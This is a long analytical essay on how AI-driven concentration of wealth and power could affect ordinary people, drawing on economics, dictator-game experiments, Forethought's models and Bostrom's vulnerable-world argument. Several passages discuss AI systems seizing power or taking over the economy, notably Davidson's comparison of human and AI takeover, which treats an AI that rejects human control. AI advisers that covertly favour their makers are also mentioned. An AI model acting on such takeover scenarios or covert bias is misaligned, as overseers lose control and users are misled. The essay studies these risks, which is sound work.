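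Olson's argument assumes that the ruler wants the country to be rich. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson partly anticipated this objection, since he thought autocrats harmed their societies more by pursuing military power, prestige and territory than by building palaces.

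### The same argument for firms

A bakery owner who cares only about money still has to bake bread that other people want. If she charges too much, a rival can take her customers, and if she pays too little, her staff can leave to work for the rival. When a better oven cuts her costs, competition makes her pass on much of the saving in lower prices. Anyone with savings can buy shares in a larger bakery and collect part of the profit. None of this requires her to like these people, or the customers to have a vote on who runs the bakery.

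The head of an AI company could get rich by selling affordable medical advice, tutoring and legal help to billions of people. Rival companies would keep prices down. Defenders of markets add that people would still find paid work even if AI could do every job better, because of comparative advantage. By this principle, total output is higher when each producer specializes in the work for which it gives up the least other output.

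Each step requires a condition that monopoly or full automation might remove.

| Step | What it assumes | Under monopoly | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes from serving customers | Ordinary people have money to spend | Survives, with higher prices and fewer sales | Fails for people who lose their wages and have no other income |
| Rivals discipline each other | Several firms compete and new ones can enter | Fails | Survives only if many firms can get good AI and the chips to run it |
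| Comparative advantage leaves people paid work | The wage is enough to live on | Weaker, since a dominant employer can pay less | Some work survives, but its pay may not cover food and rent |
| Goods become cheap | Firms pass on savings, and land and energy do not become dearer | Largely fails, because the owner can keep the saving | Helps anyone with some income |
| Shareholding spreads the gains | Most people own a meaningful amount | Survives if ownership is broad | Survives if ownership is broad, and matters far more |

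In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) doubts that the United States meets the conditions on competition and ownership even now. He describes antitrust enforcement as weak or nonexistent and wealth as far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age. He thinks that if AI had arrived in the 1950s or 1960s, when regulation was strong and taxes were strongly progressive, the country would very likely have contained the damage. If he is right, the market case depends partly on laws that a very rich owner has an interest in weakening.

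### What comparative advantage promises

Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 letters or 100 contracts in an hour, while a clerk can write 20 letters or one contract in a day. The AI is faster at both. But in the time each takes to write one contract, the AI could write 10 letters and the clerk could write 20, so the clerk should write letters. Her day's work frees the AI for one fiftieth of an hour, in which it can write two contracts.

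Comparative advantage gives the clerk a job, as economists claim it will. But no employer will pay her more for the day than the price of one fiftieth of an hour of AI time. That limit is $1 if an hour costs $50, and $1,000 if AI time is so productive that an hour costs $50,000. Comparative advantage alone does not determine which limit applies.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argues that wages would be reasonably high. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work given enough compute, meaning computing resources. He assumes competitive markets and a supply of compute that grows without limit. In the simplest case, where AI does some of every kind of work, output becomes

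Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the supply of compute, H is human labour measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is what a unit of compute produces. A worker who saves one unit of compute earns A, however large Q becomes. Wages therefore don't collapse, and Restrepo concludes that the average wage would be higher than before such AI existed.

Labour's share of income, however, is H/(Q + H). It is 50% when Q equals H and 1% when Q is 99 times H. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the computers in the economy could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Labour's share would then approach zero, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the compute.

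Restrepo also argues that people could not keep the most important jobs for themselves. Human labour cannot grow as fast as compute, so any essential task left entirely to people would hold back the rest of the economy, and AI would eventually do at least part of it. He suggests that people might keep some inessential work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, because the large supply of workers would keep pay too low for automation to be worthwhile.

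General welfare depends more on what a wage buys than on labour's share of income, so this result supports much of the case for markets. But the result is an average, and some workers could do much worse. If AI improved faster at bookkeeping than at everything else, the most a bookkeeper could earn would fall, and the model does not guarantee that it would stay above the cost of food. The model also does not cover whether people who earn a millionth of national income would keep their political influence.

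### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to the owners of machines, people could still prosper by being owners. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, started a dispute at the end of 2025 over whether they would be. It begins with Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn better returns.

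Some critics think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed labour. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands. As the rich accumulated more capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose. But if robots could do all the work, their owners could keep adding more without making each one much less useful. Capital's share of income, which has ranged between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%.

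Incomes would then be about as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, which Trammell and Patel think is the wrong asset, since a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots.

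The newest AI companies are often private and open only to large investors. Private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones by importing equipment that made their underused workers more productive. If labour no longer matters, that method will stop working and poor countries will suffer too.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* by asking which input would be scarcest. Everyone has one brain, so earning power from thinking is fairly evenly spread, whereas a person can accumulate and inherit capital without limit. Because companies can copy AI software almost instantly onto any available hardware, Growiec and colleagues expect compute and robots to be the bottleneck and nearly all the income to go to whoever owns them. On this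 account, spreading the software widely would do little to spread income unless people also owned the hardware or received a share of the income from it.

Chance could concentrate wealth further. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models fortunes as growing at random rates, so some happen to earn more than others and the differences compound. The paper also warns against reading too much into past data, because much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and firms' mark-ups, not from productive machines.

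In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100%. He compares the stock of capital to a leaky bucket. Owners must replace what wears out or becomes obsolete before they can add anything, and the more capital they have, the more they must replace. Rapid progress in AI increases these losses because each new generation of chips reduces the value of the last. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and savers want a 3% return for waiting, capital must yield 33% a year indefinitely, however much has accumulated, for the stock to keep growing. Otherwise growth stops at some point, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%, and workers still get the rest.

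Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing without limit, which Albrecht doubts. Albrecht's objection is a good reason not to treat a zero labour share as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about whether governments would still depend on workers. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 20%, they might be richer than today in a much larger economy, but a government would have far less reason to care whether they were healthy enough to work.

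Workers may also matter as savers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the investment needed to keep automation going. Even if machines already do a large share of the work, this investment depends partly on savings from wages until the income from machines can pay for all of it. The paper calls that point "breakaway". Before then, impoverishing workers would slow the growth of automation.

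Economists also disagree about whether taxes could spread the gains. Trammell and Patel want a steep global tax on capital. Albrecht replies that savers would invest less, which would lower wages for as long as workers still need machines to work with. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would be inefficient but think essentially nothing else would contain inequality. They also expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, since a government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard.

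The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that the key assumptions in this kind of debate are often unstated and sometimes absurd. One assumption that matters here is that property remains secure. Someone with ten shares in a robot company will receive dividends only if courts make the company pay them, and small shareholders have little power to make courts act. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats it as a tail risk that the world economy becomes radically concentrated and breaks democratic institutions, and thinks a superabundant world with unprecedented freedom is also possible. In the good outcome, ordinary people's shares may keep them comfortable, but only if the institutions that protect those shares survive.

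### Customers who are not people

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why competing firms might let their customers become destitute, even though they need someone to buy what they make. Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers. One firm replaces a worker who earns 100 with a machine that costs 40, saving 60. The worker then buys 80 less, spread evenly across the ten firms. If lost sales are simply lost profit, the firm that automated loses 8 and comes out 52 ahead, while the other nine lose 72 between them. Each firm has the same incentive to automate, but the ten together lose 20 each time one of them does.

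A single firm that owned all ten businesses would keep the worker, because it would otherwise lose 80 to save 60. It would have what Olson called an encompassing interest, and none of the ten competitors has one. Competition protects the bakery's customers from high prices, but here it also costs them their income. Spending by the owners replaces some of the lost sales, but the paper finds that this doesn't remove the problem, because each firm still shares its customers with its rivals.

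Even the single firm keeps the worker only because he is a customer, and Drago and Laine argue that an economy could run without customers like him. The owners of AI would have their own goals, such as colonising Mars, enlarging their territory or securing their position, which could take up vast amounts of production. Companies could earn money by supplying one another with energy, chips, robots and land, and much of the economy could eventually run in loops that contain no ordinary consumers. A café chain would fail as its customers lost their income, but its landlord might earn more than ever by letting the site to a data centre.

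The owners Drago and Laine describe still want things, and somebody profits by supplying them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario called the Production Web in which even the owners lose control. Companies automate one department after another and begin to favour trading partners that also operate at machine speed, until clusters of them trade only with each other. Governments offer tax incentives to attract these companies, which bring in large revenues without needing schools or hospitals.

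OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay from autumn 2026, gives a similar account. Dean Ball, again writing for himself, adapted it from a lecture at Harvard. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the manufacturing, all better than people assisted by AI. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If that happens everywhere, he argues, the market may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, or more.

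Ball thinks many people in the AI industry quietly expect something like this, and he opposes it. He does not claim to know how it would turn out. Machines that held people in high regard might share their wealth with them, a few people might hold extraordinary power over everyone else, or everyone might lose power together. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical report on the lecture, objects that his remedies could themselves concentrate power by restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps leading to nationalisation of the industry.

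Which of these outcomes the owners face may matter little to people who own no machines. Growiec and colleagues model a share of income going to foreign investors, and point out that replacing these investors with autonomous AI would not change the result for domestic inequality. In both cases, the income reaches the population only if someone taxes it or chooses to give it away.

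## The case that secure rulers would be generous

If nearly all income goes to a few owners whom nobody can tax, everyone else lives on what those owners choose to give away. Some writers think the owners would give plenty. They argue that people treat others well for many reasons besides fear, and that a ruler who had everything could be generous at almost no cost.

### Macaulay's reply to Mill

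Thomas Macaulay made an early version of this case in 1829, when he reviewed James Mill's essay on government. In *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays; Vol. 2*, he asked whether any of the several hundred absolute princes who had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries had been as greedy and cruel as Mill's theory required. He thought that neither Philip II of Spain nor Louis XV of France had been.

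Mill admitted that Denmark's absolute king governed well, but he took the conflicting evidence as a reason to argue from human nature instead. Macaulay found this absurd, because a theory that implies every absolute ruler governs badly is wrong if even one governs well.

Macaulay accepted that rulers take as much as they can of whatever they want, but he argued that food, drink and comfort are cheap to provide. Even a prosperous gentleman's spending on his kitchen and cellar, he observed, goes mostly on keeping up his name as a good host. A poor country could supply its king with every bodily pleasure at little expense. The wants that come from imagination have no such limit, and Macaulay thought the most common of them was the good opinion of other people. People want it even from those who can do nothing to help or hurt them, and many want fame after death.

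Macaulay then wrote a parody to show how little anyone can prove from a single motive. Mill had said elsewhere that contempt is so painful that, properly directed, it could almost replace other punishments. From this Macaulay "proved" that rulers never harm their people, because harming them would earn their bad opinion, which is painful, and nobody causes himself pain. Mill's proof was no better, because it also left out half of human nature. Everyone has some desires they can satisfy only by hurting others and some they can satisfy only by pleasing them. "The whole question is a question of degree," Macaulay concluded. He added that Mill's premise would defeat Mill's own remedy, elected representatives, because they are also a small group with power and would vote to keep their seats for life.

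Macaulay's argument defeats the claim that unchecked rulers must ruin the public, but he did not claim to have shown that they would treat it well. The love of esteem is an uncertain replacement for accountability. A ruler may care only about the opinion of his own circle, as West Indian slaveholders could while still regarding one another as gentlemen. He may also win unearned admiration by controlling what people hear. 80,000 Hours describes AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, and whoever controlled such advisers could use them to be popular with people he neglected.

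Macaulay also guessed that people desire esteem because they first learn to value the opinion of those who can hurt or serve them, and that the habit persists after the reason for it is gone. If he was right, someone who grew up needing teachers, colleagues and customers would still want their good opinion after gaining absolute power. Heirs who had never needed anyone might not acquire the habit.

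### A thousandth of a very large sum

Macaulay's point about cheap pleasures becomes much stronger if AI makes the world rich. World output is now about $110 trillion a year. If it grew a thousandfold and one ruler controlled all of it, a gift of 0.1% would equal everything the world produces today. Shared equally among eight billion people, it would give each of them nearly $14,000 a year. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 800 million people now live on less than $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. Their incomes would rise at least twelvefold.

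A ruler still needs some reason to give up the 0.1%. A commenter on *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar's post announcing the 80,000 Hours profile, points out that each extra thing people buy for themselves adds less to their satisfaction than the last. The commenter argues that for a ruler with the resources of whole galaxies, even a weak wish to help others would matter more than any remaining selfish wants.

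A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a ruler keeps c trillion dollars, gives away g trillion, and values the result at

ln(c) + 0.1g

Suppose a ruler who keeps c trillion dollars values an extra trillion for himself at 1/c, which shrinks as he gets richer, and an extra trillion for others at a constant 0.1. The two values are equal when he has kept $10 trillion, so he keeps that much and gives away the rest. With $5 trillion he gives nothing, with $20 trillion he gives half, and with $110,000 trillion he gives 99.99%.

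Now suppose he also wants monuments to himself, and values each trillion spent on them at 0.11, however many he has already built. He keeps about nine trillion for his own comfort and spends everything else on monuments. He gives nothing away, however rich he becomes, even though he cares about other people as much as he did before.

The abundance argument therefore depends on whether the ruler has any want that never runs out. A person can use only so many palaces, but the desire for territory and prestige that worried Olson may have no such limit. *The value of moral diversity*, a post from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes national glory and copies of oneself among the possible objects of such a want. According to the post, most people today may have wants that level off, but wants could become harder to satisfy once people have met their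 ordinary ones, or once technology lets a single person enjoy vast resources.

### Rulers with nothing to fear

Autocrats censor newspapers and torture dissidents partly to protect their own position. 80,000 Hours points out that a ruler guaranteed to stay in power forever would gain nothing by this, though spite or fanaticism might still drive him to it. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson similarly grants that nasty people often behave badly because it gets them something, and that a world leader with amazing technology and plenty of everything has less left to gain.

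However, this argument requires the ruler to be almost completely secure. Suppose a crackdown would reduce the risk of a successful revolt from one in a thousand to zero. To a ruler who cares only about his income, the crackdown is worth a thousandth of everything he could lose, or $110 trillion a year if he controls an economy a thousand times the size of today's world economy. Machines that could watch and arrest people would also make the crackdown cheap. As long as any danger remains, abundance gives a ruler more reason to repress people, because he has more to protect. He could therefore rule brutally for years while securing his position, even if his rule was mild for centuries afterwards.

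But complete security would remove a ruler's selfish reasons for kindness as well as for cruelty, so how he acts would depend on what else he wants.

### Giving and taking in the laboratory

Experimental economists use the dictator game to study how people give when they have no reason to fear the recipient. One player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to pass to a stranger, who cannot refuse the offer or retaliate. A purely selfish player would keep everything. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of many such experiments, in which players often gave something away.

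How much people give depends on who is watching and who will receive the money. When nobody, including the experimenters, could learn what each player had chosen, giving fell by about half. When players learned the recipients' family names, average gifts rose from 18% to 27% of the money. In another experiment, where players could identify the recipients and learn a little about them, gifts averaged 52%, and about 40% of players gave away more than half.

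These results fit Macaulay's view that people want to be well thought of. They give less reason to expect a ruler to be generous to billions of strangers, although he would at least make his choices in public.

In 2007 the economist John List let players take some of the other person's money as well as give away their own, and giving fell. Engel reported that the option to take had no statistically significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust except on this point. They objected to how he had coded the option, and in their replication it reduced giving substantially.

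In the standard dictator game, a player can only keep money or give some to a stranger, and some players may give a little because they do not want to choose the most selfish option. When players can also take the stranger's money, merely keeping their own may seem restrained. This second version matters here because an absolute ruler can always take.

*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015) reports a more direct test of the effect of power. Leaders in a series of games decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could choose options that earned them more but left the group with less in total. They were more likely to do so when the experimenters gave them more followers or more freedom of choice. In a second study, which followed leaders over time, the more honest ones behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect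 of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both high power and high testosterone, though this more specific result should carry less weight until other teams have repeated it.

The experimenters decided who got more power, so the result cannot be explained by greedy people seeking it out. This supports the claim that power corrupts, at least for small amounts of power over small amounts of money.

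None of these games gives players anything close to absolute power. The players are often students, and they divide modest sums under rules that the experimenter enforces. Afterwards they return to lives in which other people can reward or punish them. Few experiments have used very high stakes. It is not obvious whether extrapolating from these games would overestimate or underestimate how much a ruler would help the public, since a ruler who gave away 0.1% would be far less generous than the average player but could still end poverty.

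Laboratory results are also averages over many players, whereas a world with one ruler depends on the generosity of a single person. Even if people give a respectable amount on average, there could be a serious chance that the ruler would give nothing.

### Who would reach the top

Rulers would be more likely to be generous if they were kinder than the average person. In its profile, 80,000 Hours says this could happen if the rise to power selected for unusually competent people, or if someone took power reluctantly because rivals were racing to build unsafe AI and concentrated power seemed the lesser evil. It does not find this argument, or the ones from abundance and security, particularly compelling.

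Davidson expects the selection to work the other way. People vary enormously in how kind they are, and he thinks someone who seized power for a small group would probably be self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). David Althaus and Tobias Baumann raise the same worry in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. Some traits that make people dangerous in power, such as ruthlessness and a talent for manipulation, can also help them gain it.

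Even if few people are ruthless, they could make up a large share of those who would seize absolute power. Suppose 1% of people are ruthless, and half of them would seize absolute power if they had the chance, compared with 1% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, 50 ruthless people and 99 others would seize it, so about a third of the potential rulers would be ruthless.

This selection is strongest for coups. It is weaker for people who become powerful without trying to, such as investors whose shares happen to soar, and would also be weaker for the reluctant ruler whom 80,000 Hours imagines. But others might find it hard to recognise that ruler, because an ambitious person would also claim to be acting reluctantly and for everyone's safety.

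### Human rulers compared with AI rulers

Davidson leans towards the view that an AI that seized power would be better than a bad human ruler. Many people assume that even a bad human ruler would be better, because a human at least wants recognisably human things.

He begins by comparing the typical human with the typical AI. Evolution favored selfishness whenever people could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful and kind. Developers can also monitor AI systems far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He therefore expects AI systems to behave better than people on average.

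But the comparison has to be between the kinds of humans and AIs that would actually seize power. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control. Davidson thinks they might still have succeeded in giving it decent aims, because wanting good things and accepting correction are partly separate traits. A human takeover would be evidence of the person's bad character, and people may hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which he considers less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over the world to be competent enough to avoid certain disasters, such as mishandling other actors' threats, though he says a human who followed AI advice could do just as well.

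Davidson published this as a rough research note and lists several weaknesses. He extrapolated from the models of early 2025, but developers might train later systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward drives such as finishing on time and avoiding unnecessary steps. An AI with those drives could fill the future with activity that had almost no value to people. He also admits that AI values are much harder to predict than human ones, so the AI that seized power might be far worse than the average. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover would probably be better in expectation.

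Whoever is right about the ranking, Davidson's reasoning weakens the assumption that having a human ruler guarantees much. How that person came to power is at least as informative.

### What the recipients could not do

A ruler might be generous for years and then stop. Hadshar's point that secure rulers have no incentive to keep promoting other people's interests also applies to their successors. If each ruler has a 90% chance of handing over to someone equally generous, the chance that the generosity lasts through ten successions is about 35%.

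Defenders of the abundance argument can point out that a ruler would save almost nothing by cancelling a gift of 0.1%. But the ruler might also barely notice if so small a payment stopped. An official could cut it by mistake, or a machine could redirect it to another project, and the recipients could not vote, strike or sue to get it back. Today, a pensioner whose payments stop can complain to a representative who wants to be re-elected.

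Secure payments would still leave out much that people care about. A ruler could keep everyone in luxury while banning their religion or deciding how they raised their children. 80,000 Hours argues that even under a benevolent dictator, a narrower set of values and ways of life would shape the future. Rulers might impose their present beliefs without questioning them. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

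In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with a comfortable dictatorship. She says she is moved mainly by common sense and by a "woolly" dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. She also mentions the view that any dictator would eventually reflect on morality and end up pursuing the good, but replies that a lone dictator might have very idiosyncratic values or might never reflect at all.

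### How many rulers would be enough

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) tries to quantify that reply. It starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of what is possible unless people deliberately aimed at the best outcomes. It draws an analogy with flight, where very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. By the same reasoning, how well the future goes depends heavily on whether anyone with power is aiming at a good one.

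Forethought gives several reasons why it would help if more people with different values shared power. One is that they could bargain. Take two rulers like the monument builder above, each of whom values a trillion spent on his own monuments at 0.11 and a trillion spent on the public at 0.10. Neither will help the public on his own. But if each agrees to move a trillion from monuments to the public, each loses 0.11 and gains 0.20 from the two trillion spent on the public, so both are better off.

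More generally, suppose each of N rulers values a unit of spending on a shared cause at m, compared with 1 for a unit spent on his own project. They all gain from a deal to fund the shared cause once

N > 1/m

If each ruler cares a thousandth as much about the shared cause as about their own interests, the deal takes more than 1,000 rulers. Forethought considers fractions from 1 down to one in a million plausible, so it expects adding rulers to keep helping until there are about a million. Such deals work only if large numbers of people can negotiate and keep their promises.

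A second benefit is the chance of including someone rare. Forethought imagines an auction of the resources in space. Most rulers are "easygoers", who would be satisfied with a pleasant human utopia in our own galaxy and care little about the rest. The distant galaxies are therefore cheap. A few rulers are "bodhisattvas", who want to use those galaxies for as much good as possible, and a few are "rivals", who want them for something incompatible. If a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals, the model implies that N rulers will on average achieve this share of the possible value:

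p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one ruler cares about the distant galaxies. Forethought illustrates the model by setting p and q at one in 10,000.

It then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything for everyone. If a fraction d of people are destroyers, the result must be multiplied by (1 − d)^N, the chance that there are none. The last column below uses a d of one in 100,000, which is within Forethought's guessed range.

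| Number of rulers | Share of possible value, no destroyers | Share if 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0 |

A third benefit is better thinking. A lone dictator may be surrounded by people who depend on him completely and are afraid to argue. Ten or a hundred rulers from different backgrounds would each meet equals who disagreed with them, unless they retreated into the company of friends and flattering AI systems. As the number of rulers rises, up to about 10,000, it also becomes more likely that one of them would adopt an unusual moral view and persuade the others that it contained something important.

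Forethought estimates that the best number of rulers is between 10,000 and a million. It warns that the figures rest on very broad guesses. Its estimate of how common bodhisattvas are, for example, runs from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought also assumes that rulers differ as much as people picked at random from around the world, whereas plotters from a single company or administration would probably think alike, so a hundred of them might add little more diversity than one. The post leaves out unfairness and the possibility that people of bad character are more likely to become rulers. Forethought thinks that including such considerations would favour spreading power more widely.

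These calculations estimate how much of the best possible future people would achieve, not the welfare of people now alive. Easygoers who wanted a pleasant human utopia might look after everyone on Earth even if none of them were a bodhisattva. A million rulers would be only about one person in 8,000. The case for moral diversity is therefore a strong objection to rule by one person or a small clique, but a much weaker one to a large oligarchy that gives everyone else no vote.

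Forethought also concedes that having more rulers brings more conflict and makes coordination harder. The destroyers in its model include people who want a catastrophe and people reckless enough to threaten one to extort concessions. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that a single ruler could do so much damage, because the others would probably foresee the danger and demand verifiable commitments first. If it is wrong about that, each additional ruler increases the risk that someone will use a weapon nobody else can stop.

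## The case that concentrated power reduces misuse

Sharing power among more people makes it more likely that someone generous will have some, but also that someone murderous will. If a small group could make a plague that killed billions, a society might be safer if very few people were able to make one. This argument doesn't require those few to be kind, because even a selfish ruler has a reason to prevent a plague that could kill them too.

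### Misuse from below and from above

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguish "bottom-up" misuse of AI by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations. To show who might misuse AI from the bottom up, they describe Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 its members released a toxic liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. A similar group might kill millions if an AI system guided it through making a contagious virus. Top-down misuse includes governments using AI to suppress dissent and companies using it to manipulate their customers. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the same division in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), treating biological and cyber weapons in the hands of small actors as one risk and AI-enabled totalitarianism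 as another.

The argument from unaccountable power covers neglect as well as top-down misuse. A government that relies on AI companies for revenue could let rural clinics close without breaking any law or wishing the patients harm.

Measures against misuse might stop a terrorist, but they would not prevent such clinic closures or reverse them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims to block bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities. Developers would protect a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and add safeguards when they train and deploy it. The paper mentions that AI could stabilise dictatorships, but treats this as a risk to society at large.

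Efforts to prevent misuse by individuals and small groups could make unaccountable power worse. The simplest way to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists is to keep it from nearly everyone, which gives the few who still have it an advantage over the public.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for accepting that danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

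Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but somebody would leak or rediscover the secret. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Sooner or later, people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom considers this lucky, since nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make before doing the physics.

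His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

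1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have very varied motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

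Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people now have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. If exactly one person in a million would release a deadly one, and those 30,000 are typical of humanity, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^30,000 ≈ 3%

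If AI gave three million people the same ability, the chance would be about 95%. If the alternative is a single ruler with a 20% chance of becoming a tyrant, and tyranny would be as bad as the plague, the ruler is safer than three million people but not safer than 30,000. The case for concentration therefore depends on how many people could use the weapon. It also depends on who they are, since the experts who can make pathogens today may be much more stable than average.

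Modest restrictions would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that each attacker could kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by a factor of several thousand, and halving the number of attackers matters only if all of them would have been enough and half would not. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people with access to the weapon would do little, and a government would have to exclude nearly everyone to make a large difference.

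### What protection would require

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks restricting technology and changing people's motives have limited promise, which leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance.

To show how far the policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1% of its output.

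But if a state refused to monitor its citizens, someone there could make a plague that killed people everywhere, so preventing this might also take a power able to overrule individual states. That power would not have to be democratic. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower would be enough if it became dominant enough to impose protective measures on the rest of the world in an emergency.

Governments might also have to build these powers before they knew they needed them. A blogger could explain how to turn a laboratory's result into a weapon just a week after it was published. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a government might have only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave most of its capacity unused. He accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use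 the system fully.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not judge whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns that relying too much on governance can do harm. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone abhors, which does not include the power to jail journalists.

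### Fewer developers and fewer rivals

Concentration could also prevent disasters that nobody wants. A company that finds a possible fault in its new AI system may want six months to investigate. If a rival is three months behind, waiting means losing the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. Bostrom describes how competition could force this choice on the leading developer. A company with no rivals would lose only six months of sales. 80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer might therefore do more to prevent AI from escaping human control.

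Having many developers is dangerous even if all of them mean well. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine research teams deciding whether to release an AI system that could speed up medicine but might also help people make biological weapons. The least cautious team decides for everyone, because one release is enough to create the risk. If ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 65%.

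A single dominant power would also have no other great power to fight. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, so that neither side could be sure of hitting back after a surprise attack. Each government might then attack out of fear that the other was about to. A single dominant state would avoid this danger, but it could still attack weaker countries or fall into civil war.

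The public would gain these benefits even if the dominant power cared little for it. For example, people who survive because nobody can make a plague are better off regardless of why their rulers prevented it. Someone who expects such weapons soon could therefore accept every premise of the argument from unaccountable power and still prefer concentrated power as the smaller danger.

### The danger of getting there

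Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2023 that governments afraid of terrorists might watch everyone and keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority. They said this could easily become an "overcorrection" that led to lasting totalitarian rule.

The contest to become the one dominant power might be dangerous even if the resulting world would be safe. 80,000 Hours argues that the prospect of extreme concentration makes powerful actors more willing to take risks, because losing would be much worse.

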